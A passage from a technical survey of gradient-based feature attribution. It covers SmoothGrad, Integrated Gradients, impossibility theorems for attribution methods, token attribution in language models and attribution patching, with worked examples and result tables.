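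Averaged absolute slopes need not be the gradient of any model. In a gradient, the first entry must change with $x_2$ at the same rate as the second changes with $x_1$. For $f(x)=x_1x_2$, the averaged absolute slopes are $E|x_2+Z_2|$ and $E|x_1+Z_1|$. At the point $(0,3)$ with $\sigma=1$, the first changes with $x_2$ at a rate of 0.997, while the second changes with $x_1$ at a rate of 0.

Choosing $\sigma$ involves a trade-off between a smooth map and one that is faithful to the original model. Smoothing multiplies a wave of frequency $m$ in the fitted function by $e^{-\sigma^2m^2/2}$, so the share of each wave that survives is:

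| $\sigma$ | Frequency 10 | Frequency 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 0.003 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 0 |

If the network's broad response has frequencies near 10 and the ripples have frequencies near 1,000, any $\sigma$ from about 0.003 to 0.01 separates them well, but no $\sigma$ does so if the frequencies overlap. The ripples are also a real part of the network's behaviour, so an analyst who wants to know which tiny perturbations could change the predicted class needs the raw gradient. The smoothed gradient describes a smoothed model, which may not be vulnerable to those perturbations.

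### Consistent estimates of the model's own response

Luo and colleagues complain that most saliency methods never specify their estimand. Theirs is the vector $\gamma$ that best predicts how the output changes under random perturbations, meaning that it minimises

$$E\bigl[(f(x+Z)-f(x)-\gamma\cdot Z)^2\bigr].$$

If the noise has mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, the solution is $\gamma=\Sigma^{-1}E[(f(x+Z)-f(x))\,Z]$. Someone with access only to the network's predictions can estimate it. Luo and colleagues say that it behaves similarly to SmoothGrad and coincides with it when $f$ is linear near the image. If the noise is normal, the two are in fact equal for any network, by the integration by parts used to derive the smoothed gradients in the fourth section.

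Replacing the expectation with a sample average works but converges slowly. The error is of order $\sqrt{P/n}$ for $P$ pixels and $n$ evaluations of the network, and a 224×224 image has 50,176 pixels. Luo and colleagues therefore assume that the map consists of a few uniform patches, and penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. They prove that the penalised estimate converges to $\gamma$, up to a constant added to every pixel. They also state that about $s\sqrt P$ evaluations are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $s$ is the number of neighbouring pairs whose true values differ.

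By that count, the penalty saves evaluations only if $s$ is below $\sqrt P=224$, the length of the outline of a single square 56 pixels wide. The theorem's bound also includes a factor, omitted from that count, of about 71 for an image of this size, and it grows with the image's width. In practice, Luo and colleagues used 10,000 evaluations per colour channel on VGG19, and the maps highlighted plausible regions, such as a golden retriever's nose and ear.

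Consistency here means convergence as the number of evaluations grows, with the network and the image held fixed. The result therefore concerns only the first claim. More evaluations give a more accurate description of this network's smoothed response, but they don't show whether another network trained on the same task would respond the same way.

### Whether stable maps need more training data

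Choi and Farnia, in *On the Generalization of Gradient-Based Neural Network Interpretations*, study how maps depend on the training set. They split the training images into disjoint parts, trained networks on different parts and compared the resulting maps for the same test images. The table gives the rank correlation between the maps, where 1 means that they order the pixels identically:

| Dataset | ResNet, 2 parts | ResNet, 16 parts | Vision transformer, 2 parts | Vision transformer, 16 parts |
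|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Caltech-256 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The networks' labels agreed more closely than their maps did. Two nearly unrelated maps cannot both be accurate estimates of the same thing, so this is good evidence against reading a map as an estimate of a property of images in general. Each map could still be accurate for its own network.

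Their theorems measure the distance between the trained network's map and the map of the best network in the class, and bound how much larger this distance is on test images than on training images. Compared with a standard bound for classification error, the bound for plain gradients has an extra factor

$$\sum_{i=1}^L\prod_{j=1}^i\gamma_j\|W_j\|,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $\|W_j\|$ is the most that layer $j$'s weights can stretch a vector, and $\gamma_j$ limits the slope and curvature of its activation function. If every product $\gamma_j\|W_j\|$ is 2 in a ten-layer network, the factor is 2,046. Keeping that part of the bound constant would then take about 2,000 times as many images.

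Choi and Farnia infer that stable saliency maps need more data than accurate predictions do. Their experiments support this, but their theorems do not prove it, because the inference compares two upper bounds, either of which may be far from the true error. The theorem for plain gradients also excludes ReLU, which has no bounded second derivative.

A more basic problem is that the best network may not be unique. If the loss depends only on the probabilities, adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the loss unchanged. When the network class allows such shifts, equally good networks can have completely different logit gradients, so the distance to "the" best map is undefined. Even a unique best network could have slopes unlike those of the true regression function, for the reasons in the last two sections.

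For SmoothGrad, the extra factor is $\sqrt d/\sigma$ for $d$ input values, and the bound allows ReLU activations. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so the factor is about 550 when $\sigma=0.1$. More noise lowers the bound, but it also pulls all maps towards a constant. By these bounds, smoothing helps only in networks whose layers amplify their inputs substantially.

### Larger networks and localisation

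One might expect larger and more accurate networks to give better maps. Cedro and Chlebus tested this with 11 networks of 7 to 303 million parameters, on chest X-rays with signs of COVID-19, photographs of cats and dogs, and chest X-rays with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). Every dataset comes with masks that mark the relevant region. If a mask covers $K$ pixels, their main score is the share of the map's $K$ highest-ranked pixels that fall inside it. A random map would score about the fraction of the image that the mask covers, which gives a chance level for comparison. These are the scores for plain gradients:

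| Network | COVID-19 | Pets | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.014 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.024 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.020 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.033 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.028 |
| Vision transformer, 86 million parameters | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.023 |
| Vision transformer, 303 million parameters | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.018 |

Most of these networks classify the pet photographs almost perfectly, but their maps are only slightly better than chance at finding the animal. Cedro and Chlebus describe the pneumothorax scores as near zero, but most are somewhat above chance, because the masks are so small that the score expected by chance is even lower.

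They ran 90 tests, across five explanation methods and two scores, for differences between smaller and larger networks of the same family. After correction for multiple testing, 42 showed a significant difference, and the largest network came first in 11 of those (26 percent). The families contain two to four networks, so if size were irrelevant, the largest would come first between a quarter and a half of the time. Most of the differences were also very small. This is fairly strong evidence that scale does not improve localisation within the range they tested, but the largest current models are far larger than that.

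Pretraining on ImageNet made the maps depend more on the learned weights. When Cedro and Chlebus randomised ten layers of a ResNet-50, the correlation with the original gradient map fell to 0.002 for the pretrained network and 0.15 for one trained from scratch. But the pretrained network's gradient maps located the relevant region better only on the pet photographs, so a better result on the randomisation check did not always mean better localisation.

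A saliency map may get a low localisation score because it misrepresents the network, or because it correctly shows that the network relies on something outside the mask. The lipstick detector in the fifth section relied mainly on the eyes, so an accurate map of it would score badly against a mask of the lips. Altering the highlighted region, as in that experiment, can distinguish these cases.

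## Integrated Gradients and the impossibility theorems

A saliency map records slopes at the photograph itself, and a slope can be zero for an input that the prediction depends on heavily. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x).$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for all larger $x$. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, although moving the input from 0 to 2 changes the output by 1.

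Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$IG_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+a(x-x')\bigr)\,da.$$

The baseline represents the absence of information, for example a black image. With a baseline of 0 in the example above, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The integral is therefore 1/2, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the full change of 1. In practice, analysts approximate the integral by averaging the gradients at 20 to 300 points on the line.

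The result depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 1.5, the same input gets an attribution of 0, because $f$ is flat between 1.5 and 2. An input that equals its baseline value always gets 0, so the black pixels of a black cat get 0 when the baseline is black.

### Completeness and linearity

An attribution method is complete if its attributions add up to $f(x)-f(x')$. Integrated Gradients is complete because the terms $(x_i-x'_i)\,\partial_if$ add up to the rate at which the output changes along the line, and integrating that rate gives the total change. If the estate agent's model values a house at €100,000 more than the baseline house, the attributions add up to €100,000. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this especially desirable when people use the output as a number, as in a model that sets insurance premiums.

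An attribution method is linear if its attributions for $af+bg$ are $a$ times those for $f$ plus $b$ times those for $g$. The attributions for the average of two models are then the average of their attributions.

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find an experiment that distinguishes a bad explanation from a bad model. If an analyst blanks out the highest-ranked pixels and the class score drops, the ranking may be right, or the network may be reacting to an image unlike any in its training data.

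The axioms do not determine a unique method. Shapley values, which the SHAP software approximates, are also complete and linear. They are computed by switching the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averaging each input's effect over all possible orders. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the line from baseline to input. Shapley values attribute half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

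Integrated Gradients was claimed to be the only method of its kind to satisfy certain axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others found counterexamples, and repair the claim by adding axioms. One of these forbids negative attributions when the output never falls along any monotone path from baseline to input. At least for very smooth (real-analytic) functions, the only methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and zero attribution for unused inputs are averages over monotone paths. Among methods that use a single monotone path, only the straight-line path of Integrated Gradients also treats interchangeable inputs equally and gives attributions that don't depend on the inputs' units.

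Integrated Gradients may also be undefined. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$, the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ runs along the kink, where neither partial derivative exists. A smooth approximation of the maximum gives each input half of the attribution.

### Integrated Gradients of an accurate regressor

With one input, completeness makes the attribution equal to $\hat f(x)-\hat f(x')$. Its error is therefore at most twice the larger error in the two predicted values, so the attribution can be consistent even if the slopes of $\hat f$ are not.

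With two inputs this guarantee disappears. Suppose that the regressor is

$$\hat f(x)=f(x)+\frac{\sin\bigl(n^2(x_1-x_2)\bigr)}{n},$$

a two-input version of the first section's ripple. On the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ the ripple is zero, but its slopes are $n$ and $-n$. At $n=1{,}000$ the predictions are within 0.001 of the truth, while the two attributions are wrong by 1,000 and $-1{,}000$. Completeness does not reveal the problem because the errors cancel in the sum. This is an unlucky line, though. For the input $(1,\,0.9)$ the line crosses many ripples, their slopes average out, and each error is at most 0.01.

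Shapley values use only values of $\hat f$, so ripples cannot distort them in this way. But they require predictions for mixtures of the baseline and the input, such as a 100 m² house with as many rooms as a 50 m² house. These predictions may be inaccurate even if $\hat f$ is accurate on real houses.

Even when the path stays within the data, Integrated Gradients can give different attributions to models that agree on all the data. The models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $5x_1-4x_2$ from the section on low-dimensional surfaces agree on every real house. Along the line of such houses from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, their attributions are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(5,-4)$.

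### Model behaviour as a hypothesis test

Even if the attributions are exact for the fitted model, it is unclear what a user can infer from them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, formalize this inference as a question about how $f$ behaves when input $x_j$ of an example $x$ varies by up to $\delta$ in either direction. A user looking for spurious features wants to know whether the output changes at all, while a user seeking recourse, meaning a way to obtain a better decision, wants to know whether raising the input increases or decreases the output.

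For spurious features, the null hypothesis is that $f$ is constant in input $j$ near $x$, and the alternative is that it varies by a substantial amount. A test takes the attributions and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Two numbers measure its quality, both for the worst model in the class:

- Specificity is the lowest probability of not rejecting when the null hypothesis is true.
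- Sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting when the null hypothesis is false.

A perfect test scores 1 on both. A coin that rejects with probability $q$, whatever the attributions, has specificity $1-q$ and sensitivity $q$. The theorem states that every test using a complete and linear method satisfies

$$\text{specificity}\le1-\text{sensitivity},$$

so no such test can guarantee better results than the coin. The model class has to be rich enough to contain piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks are. The theorem also covers baselines drawn from a distribution, for which the attributions add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output over the baselines. It needs only a weak form of linearity: when $f$ is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's attribution must depend only on its own function.

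### Three models with the same attribution

The proof builds models with the same attributions and different behaviour near $x$. Suppose that price depends only on floor area, the baseline is 50 m² and the house has 100 m². In thousands of euros, consider three models for houses of at least 50 m²:

| Model | Price at 50 m² | Price at 100 m² | Attribution | Price at 110 m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200+2(x-50)$ | 200 | 300 | 100 | 320 |
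| $200+2.5(x-50)-2.5\max(x-90,0)$ | 200 | 300 | 100 | 300 |
| $200+3(x-50)-5\max(x-90,0)$ | 200 | 300 | 100 | 280 |

Completeness forces the attribution to be $f(100)-f(50)=100$ for all three models, but within 10 m² of the house the first rises, the second is flat and the third falls. A test based only on the attribution must reject with the same probability $q$ for all three. The second model limits the test's specificity to $1-q$, and the first limits its sensitivity to $q$. The two therefore sum to at most 1, which is the theorem for this case.

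With more inputs, we can add up one such function per input. By linearity, we can then bend each one near $x$ without changing any attribution. Conversely, models that are identical near 100 m² can have any attribution if they predict different prices at 50 m².

This works only if the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood. If the agent asked about changes of up to 60 m², the neighbourhood would include the baseline of 50 m², and a non-zero attribution would prove that the model is not constant within the neighbourhood.

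### Trained networks and direct queries

The theorem concerns the worst model in a class, and trained networks might behave better. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues repeatedly trained networks to high accuracy on real data, then compared SHAP values and Integrated Gradients for various inputs with how each network behaved near those inputs. In the tests they highlight, on recourse with wine-quality data and on spurious features with CIFAR-10 photographs, sensitivity and specificity were close to those of random guessing. Some tests were right more than half the time, but only because one answer was more common than the other, and guessing did just as well.

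For everyday use, these experimental results are more worrying than the theorem, because nobody designed the networks to defeat an attribution method. But the experiments cover only two kinds of question, and the results could differ for other baselines and neighbourhood sizes.

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that a user can answer such questions by evaluating the model repeatedly. Suppose the agent wants to know whether the predicted price changes by €20,000 or more anywhere within 20 m² of the current floor area, and she knows that the model's slope never exceeds €10,000 per square metre. If the price differs by €20,000 at some size, it must differ from the current price over a stretch of at least 2 m², because a €20,000 change takes at least 2 m² at that slope. A random query in the 40 m² range hits this stretch with a probability of at least 5 percent, so 59 queries detect the change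 with a probability of at least 95 percent. If the model is constant, the test never gives a false positive.

In general, for a change of size $\varepsilon$, a maximum slope $L$ and $n$ queries, the bound of Bilodeau and colleagues has specificity 1 and sensitivity

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

(The fraction is four times that in the house calculation, perhaps because the definitions of $\varepsilon$ or $\delta$ differ.) For a single input, evenly spaced queries are better still, and eleven would certainly find the change.

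The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. If a change shows up in only 5 percent of the range of each of ten inputs, a random query has a probability of about $10^{-13}$ of finding it, and the agent would need about 30 trillion queries. She also needs a value for $L$, and for a deep network the provable bounds on the slope can be far too high to be useful.

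### Plain gradients and finite changes

The theorem does not cover plain gradients, because they are not complete, as the saturation example shows. They give the response to an infinitesimal change exactly. At 100 m², the gradients of the three house models are 2, 0 and $-2$, so they correctly distinguish the rising, flat and falling prices.

This helps little when the question is about a finite change. At 100 m², the model $300+5\max(x-101,\,0)$ has the same value and gradient as a model that always predicts 300, so no test that uses only the gradient there can distinguish them. At 110 m², however, the first predicts 345.

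Full linearity is enough to make attributions fail at determining whether $f$ is constant, with or without completeness. Place $d+1$ narrow triangular bumps side by side along input $j$, inside the neighbourhood but away from $x$ itself. Each bump is a possible model and has a vector of $d$ attributions. Any $d+1$ vectors in $d$ dimensions are linearly dependent, so some nonzero combination of the bumps has the same all-zero attributions as a model whose output is always zero. But the combination varies near $x$, and we can scale it up to vary as much as we like. The argument applies to gradients, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients.

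A bound on curvature rules out such bumps. If the second derivative of $f$ along the input never exceeds $B$ in size, Taylor's theorem gives

$$\bigl|f(x+s)-f(x)-s f'(x)\bigr|\le\frac{Bs^2}{2}.$$

The gradient therefore gives the correct sign of the change whenever $|f'(x)|>B|s|/2$. For a slope of 2 and a change of 10 m², this holds if $B$ is below 0.4. Integrated Gradients gives the average slope over the 50 m² between the baseline and the house, which can differ from the slope at the house by up to $25B$, so it guarantees the correct sign only if $B$ is below about 0.07.

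The two methods also give similar attributions when curvature is low. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves that any complete, linear method that gives unused inputs zero attribution must return the gradient times $x-x'$, plus a remainder. On the unit cube the remainder is at most $L_xdM/2$, where $M$ is the largest curvature of $f$ in any direction and $L_x$ limits how much the attributions can change when the values of $f$ change slightly. The ripple along $x_1-x_2$ shows that Integrated Gradients has no finite $L_x$, so the theorem does not apply to it, but a direct calculation shows that its remainder is at most $M\sqrt d/2$.

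ReLU networks have no curvature bound because their slope jumps at every kink, but SmoothGrad's averaging provides one. If the slope of $f$ never exceeds $L$, normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ limits the curvature of the smoothed model to about $0.8L/\sigma$. The smoothed gradient can guarantee the sign of a change of size $s$ only if $\sigma$ is above about $0.4s$. For a change of 10 m², the agent would need noise with a standard deviation above about 4 m², and the guarantee would apply to the smoothed model, not to $f$.

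### Recourse and robustness

A different impossibility theorem applies to every attribution method, whether or not it is complete or linear. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, consider a user who can change the input by a distance of at most $\delta$ and wants a better decision. They call a method recourse sensitive if, whenever such a change exists, the attribution vector, whatever its length, points towards one that works. A method is robust if its attributions vary continuously with the input, so that similar users get similar advice.

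Fokkema and colleagues prove that for any reasonable definition of a better decision, there is a continuous model for which no method has both properties. The theorem requires that the definition depend only on the model's outputs before and after the change, and that the input space contain a line segment longer than $\delta$ along which the user may move.

One of their examples is an automatic check of profile pictures, which accepts a picture if the person stands out enough from the background. Let $x$ be the difference in brightness between the person and the background, and let the contrast score be $f(x)=x^2$, with acceptance at 1 or above. Suppose the user can change $x$ by up to 1.5, and take equal brightness ($x=0$) as the baseline for Integrated Gradients:

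| Brightness difference $x$ | Changes that work | Gradient $2x$ | Integrated Gradients $x^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-0.9$ | Darker only | $-1.8$ | 0.81 |
| $-0.3$ | Darker or brighter | $-0.6$ | 0.09 |
| 0 | Darker or brighter | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | Brighter only | 1.8 | 0.81 |

The impossibility already holds for this quadratic, because any recourse-sensitive method must give a negative number at $-0.9$ and a positive number at $0.9$. If the method is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, and there it gives no usable advice even though good options exist.

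How much this matters depends on the method. The gradient fails only at $x=0$, and SmoothGrad gives the same values here. Integrated Gradients fails there too, and also for every $x$ between $-1$ and $-0.5$, where its positive sign would lead users to brighten a picture they need to darken. The value 0.81 correctly measures how much contrast the picture has compared with the baseline, but its sign doesn't indicate which way to change the picture. Recommending the nearest acceptable picture always works, but the advice jumps from darker to brighter at $x=0$, so it isn't robust.

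Fokkema and colleagues suggest returning a set of attributions, such as "darker or brighter", instead of a single vector. They also give conditions on $f$ under which one vector is enough. Linear models satisfy these conditions because the same direction helps every user. For users who can change only one input, the paper characterises exactly which functions cause the conflict.

### Rebuilding the axioms

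Taimeskhanov and Garreau respond to these difficulties by dropping completeness and keeping linearity. They start with the simplest possible models, which return 1 inside a box and 0 outside, and choose an attribution for each box directly. Sums of boxes can approximate any continuous model on a bounded region, so linearity extends the choice to all such models. With two inputs, one natural choice gives the first input the attribution

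$$\int_0^1f(x_1,y)\,dy,$$

the average output when the first input keeps its value and the second varies uniformly. Other choices recover other existing methods.

The framework shows clearly what an analyst assumes by choosing a method, but the argument with the triangular bumps still applies to it, because that argument uses only linearity. With a single input, the formula above reduces to $f(x)$, so all three house models get an attribution of 300. An analyst who plots the average output over a range of values of $x_1$ learns much more, because the plot uses the model's outputs at many points.

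### Stabler paths

Other researchers keep the path from baseline to input and change how it distributes credit. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, split each small change in output along the path among the inputs using the weights

$$w_i=\frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_je^{g_j^2/\tau}},$$

where $g_i$ is the slope along input $i$. A larger $\tau$ makes the weights more equal and less sensitive to erratic gradients. They prove that the part of the instability that comes from changing weights has a bound proportional to $1/\tau$, assuming that both $f$ and its gradient are Lipschitz. The second assumption is again a curvature bound.

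On photographs, across eleven networks, their attributions were on average about 47 times more stable under small changes to the image than those of the next-best method, and their localisation score was about 24 percent higher. The average lead was only 0.44 percent on tests of whether the highest-ranked pixels drive the prediction. The method therefore makes maps much more stable without noticeably improving how faithfully they rank the pixels the network relies on.

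The weights add up to 1, so the method is complete, but it is not linear and it gives credit to inputs that the model doesn't use. For $f(x)=x_1$ with one unused second input and $\tau=3$, the value that Myana and colleagues found effective across several networks, the unused input gets 42 percent of the credit. As $\tau$ grows, every input's share approaches the same value, so the shares become stable but uninformative about the model. With a single input, the attribution is still $f(x)-f(x')$, so the three house models remain indistinguishable.

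### Stating the question

Sarpong and Commey propose that researchers report the choices behind each attribution, and provide a ten-item checklist. They list five choices: what it means for an input to be absent, the baseline, the path, the distribution of any random perturbations, and the rule for passing credit back through a network. Some of the disagreement between methods comes from these choices. They cite an earlier comparison of six methods, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

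Bilodeau and colleagues show that attributions from complete and linear methods do not determine how the model behaves near the input. Such methods exist, so it is wrong to summarise the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. If the baseline is reported, readers know what comparison an attribution describes, but they cannot infer the effect of a different change.

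An analyst may also have a question about the data rather than the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* summarises work showing that gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP give non-zero importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the output but help a model correct another input. Suppose a surveyor's measurements of floor area contain an error, and the records list that error separately. The best model of price subtracts the error from the measured area, so the error gets a negative gradient even though it is unrelated to price. This attribution correctly describes both the model and the regression function, but it would mislead an analyst looking for columns that are associated with price on their own.

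## Gradient attribution in language models

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. It first looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding, which usually has hundreds or thousands of entries. The rest of the computation is differentiable, so an analyst can take the gradient of an output, such as the log-probability of the next token, with respect to each embedding. But a token, unlike the floor area of a house, cannot change by a small amount. Tokens occupy isolated points in the embedding space, and almost every small step from one of them leads to a vector that belongs to no token.

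The true probability of the next token is defined only for sequences of actual tokens. It has no slope between "dog" and "cat", so the model's derivative has no true derivative to converge to. The gradient still describes exactly how the fitted model responds to very small changes in its input, but analysts usually want to know what the model would do if a token were removed or replaced, which is a large change.

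### Scores for tokens

Let $M$ be the output, $e_i$ the embedding of token $i$, and $g_i$ the gradient of $M$ with respect to $e_i$. One possible score is the length of $g_i$. Gradient times input instead uses

$$s_i=e_i\cdot g_i.$$

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes this score as an approximation to the token's influence under infinitesimal changes. The score is also the first-order estimate of how far $M$ would fall if we replaced the embedding with the zero vector. If we replaced the token with one whose embedding is $r$, the estimated change in $M$ would be $(r-e_i)\cdot g_i$.

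The estimate for a real replacement token is easier to defend than the estimate for a zero vector, because the zero vector has no fixed meaning. Suppose we add the same vector $c$ to every embedding and subtract it again in the network's next operation. All outputs and gradients stay the same, but gradient times input changes by $c\cdot g_i$. The estimate $(r-e_i)\cdot g_i$ doesn't change, because $c$ cancels when we subtract $e_i$ from $r$.

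In a toy model of sentiment, each word has a single number ("not" is $-1$, "very" is 1, "good" is 1 and "bad" is $-1$), and a two-word phrase's score is the product of its words' numbers. "Not good" scores $-1$, with a gradient of 1 for "not" and $-1$ for "good".

| Change to "not good" | True change | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "not" with the zero vector | 1 | 1 |
| Replace "not" with "very" | 2 | 2 |
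| Replace "good" with "bad" | 2 | 2 |
| Replace both words, giving "very bad" | 0 | 4 |

The estimates for single words are exact because the product is linear in each word. The size of the effect depends on the replacement, and the effects of replacing words separately do not sum to the effect of replacing them together. In a real model, the response to a single replacement is also nonlinear.

Several variants are meant to correct for this. Integrated Gradients and gradient Shapley average the gradients at points between a baseline and the input, although those points are not tokens either. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds information from second derivatives. Occlusion masks or replaces each token in turn and reruns the model instead of using gradients. This measures the effect of each change directly but requires one run per token.

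### Deletion tests

To evaluate token scores, researchers usually replace the highest-ranked tokens with filler and measure how quickly the model's confidence in its original answer falls. The filler differs between papers. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses padding tokens, *DMDIntel* (2026) uses whitespace, and *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces whole sentences with end-of-sequence tokens. As the toy model suggests, the choice of filler can change the result. Some of the fall in confidence may also be due to the unusual input, as with blanked-out pixels.

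Recent tests indicate that basic attributions can be improved. *Explaining the Reasoning* compared five basic attribution methods with graph-based versions of each. The graph-based version won all 40 comparisons on two question-answering datasets, using 500 examples with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, and all 40 on mathematics problems with four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The comparisons share models and examples, so each set provides far fewer than 40 independent confirmations. *HETA* reports the best results for its own method on all five of its deletion and insertion measures.

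Deletion tests can reward an incomplete explanation, because removing one decisive word is enough to change the answer. On HateXplain, a collection of posts labelled for hate speech, *DMDIntel* found that masking the tokens chosen by Integrated Gradients lowered accuracy a lot, even though the method concentrated on a few explicit slurs and missed words that mattered because of their context.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) compared its own method with others, including gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, in deletion and insertion tests on Llama and Mistral. Its method came second on deletion with Llama and third with Mistral, and did slightly worse on insertion. The paper attributes this to the method spreading its scores over many words, so that a little noise can swap their order. Tests that use only the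 ranking penalise such swaps even when the scores are nearly equal.

### Attribution patching

Analysts also want to know which parts of a model produce an answer. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, such as "City: Barcelona, Country:" and "City: Beijing, Country:". They then copy one internal activation from the second run into the first and measure how much the log-probability of "Spain" changes. If the activation changes from $a$ to $a+\delta$, its effect is

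$$\Delta=M(a+\delta)-M(a).$$

This requires a separate run for every activation. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with a first-order estimate,

$$\hat\Delta=\nabla_aM\cdot\delta,$$

which takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all the activations together. The step $\delta$ leads to an activation that the model really produces on another prompt, so the estimate at least concerns a meaningful change. It can still be badly wrong if $M$ bends along the way.

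Attention is a simple example. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a softmax turns its scores for the earlier tokens into weights. With two earlier tokens whose scores differ by $z$, the weight on the first is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. If a patch moves $z$ from 6 to $-6$, the weight falls from 0.9975 to 0.0025. The gradient estimate of this change is the slope at $z=6$, which is 0.00247, times $-12$. That gives $-0.030$, which is about 34 times too small.

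AtP\*, the method of Kramár and colleagues, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. This takes less computation than two extra forward passes for all the heads together. Other corrections use gradients or second derivatives at more points. In the softmax example they give:

| Method | Change in attention weight |
|---|---|
| Exact, as in AtP\* | $-0.995$ |
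| Slope at the start (attribution patching) | $-0.030$ |
| Average of the slopes at the two ends | $-0.030$ |
| Average of the slopes at ten points in between | $-0.995$ |
| Slope and second derivative at the start | $-0.206$ |
| The same, in five shorter steps | $-0.991$ |

Averaging the gradients at the two ends does not help because the softmax is flat at both. One second-order step helps only a little because the change is too large to approximate from the starting point alone.

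AtP\* also addresses cancellation. Suppose an activation raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.10. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 10 percent too large, the estimated total is 0.01, and the activation looks unimportant. Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute estimates. If there are 20 layers and the indirect effect passes through only one, this raises the score from 0.01 to about 0.06. The correction requires one backward pass per layer, and it helps less when the analyst averages over many prompts, because cancellation usually occurs only on particular prompts.

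They recommend using the estimates as a filter and then patching the top candidates exactly. Exact patching reveals which candidates scored too high, but it doesn't catch activations that scored too low to be selected, so both corrections target scores that are too low. On Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, even uncorrected attribution patching found the important activations with less computation than any of the gradient-free shortcuts they tried, such as patching random groups. To check for missed activations, they patch random subsets of the remaining activations and compute a statistical upper bound on the largest effect among them.

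### Agreement with full replacement

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, they divided the average error of the estimates by the range of the true effects. Attribution patching had errors between 7 and 69 percent. The table shows six of the combinations. In the names task, the model completes sentences such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", and in the facts task, it recalls a fact.

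| Model | Task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five second-order steps | Average of ten gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Names | 18% | 12% | 3% | 3% |
| Pythia-410M | Names | 22% | 47% | 18% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Facts | 52% | 43% | 41% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Names | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 53% | 51% | 49% | – |
| Gemma-2-9B | Facts | 61% | 57% | 57% | – |

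The last column shows Integrated Gradients along the path from $a$ to $a+\delta$, computed separately for each attention head. Zhang and Wang did not run it on the larger models because it would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task. Their second-order correction adds $\frac12\delta^TH\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ with respect to the activation. One step takes about twice as much compute as attribution patching, and five steps take as much as ten gradients.

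The corrections work well on the names task, except on Pythia-410M, where a single step overshoots. The errors on facts are harder to explain. By completeness, the average gradient along the path, multiplied by $\delta$, equals the exact effect, so averaging over enough points should bring the error close to zero. On three of the facts tasks, the last two methods agree to within half a percentage point, yet they differ from full replacement by 32 to 64 percent. Curvature probably does not cause most of this remaining error, which may come from a difference between what the gradient calculation changes and what the full replacement changes.

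Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term to flag unreliable estimates. Their score is

$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^TH\delta|}{2|\hat\Delta|},$$

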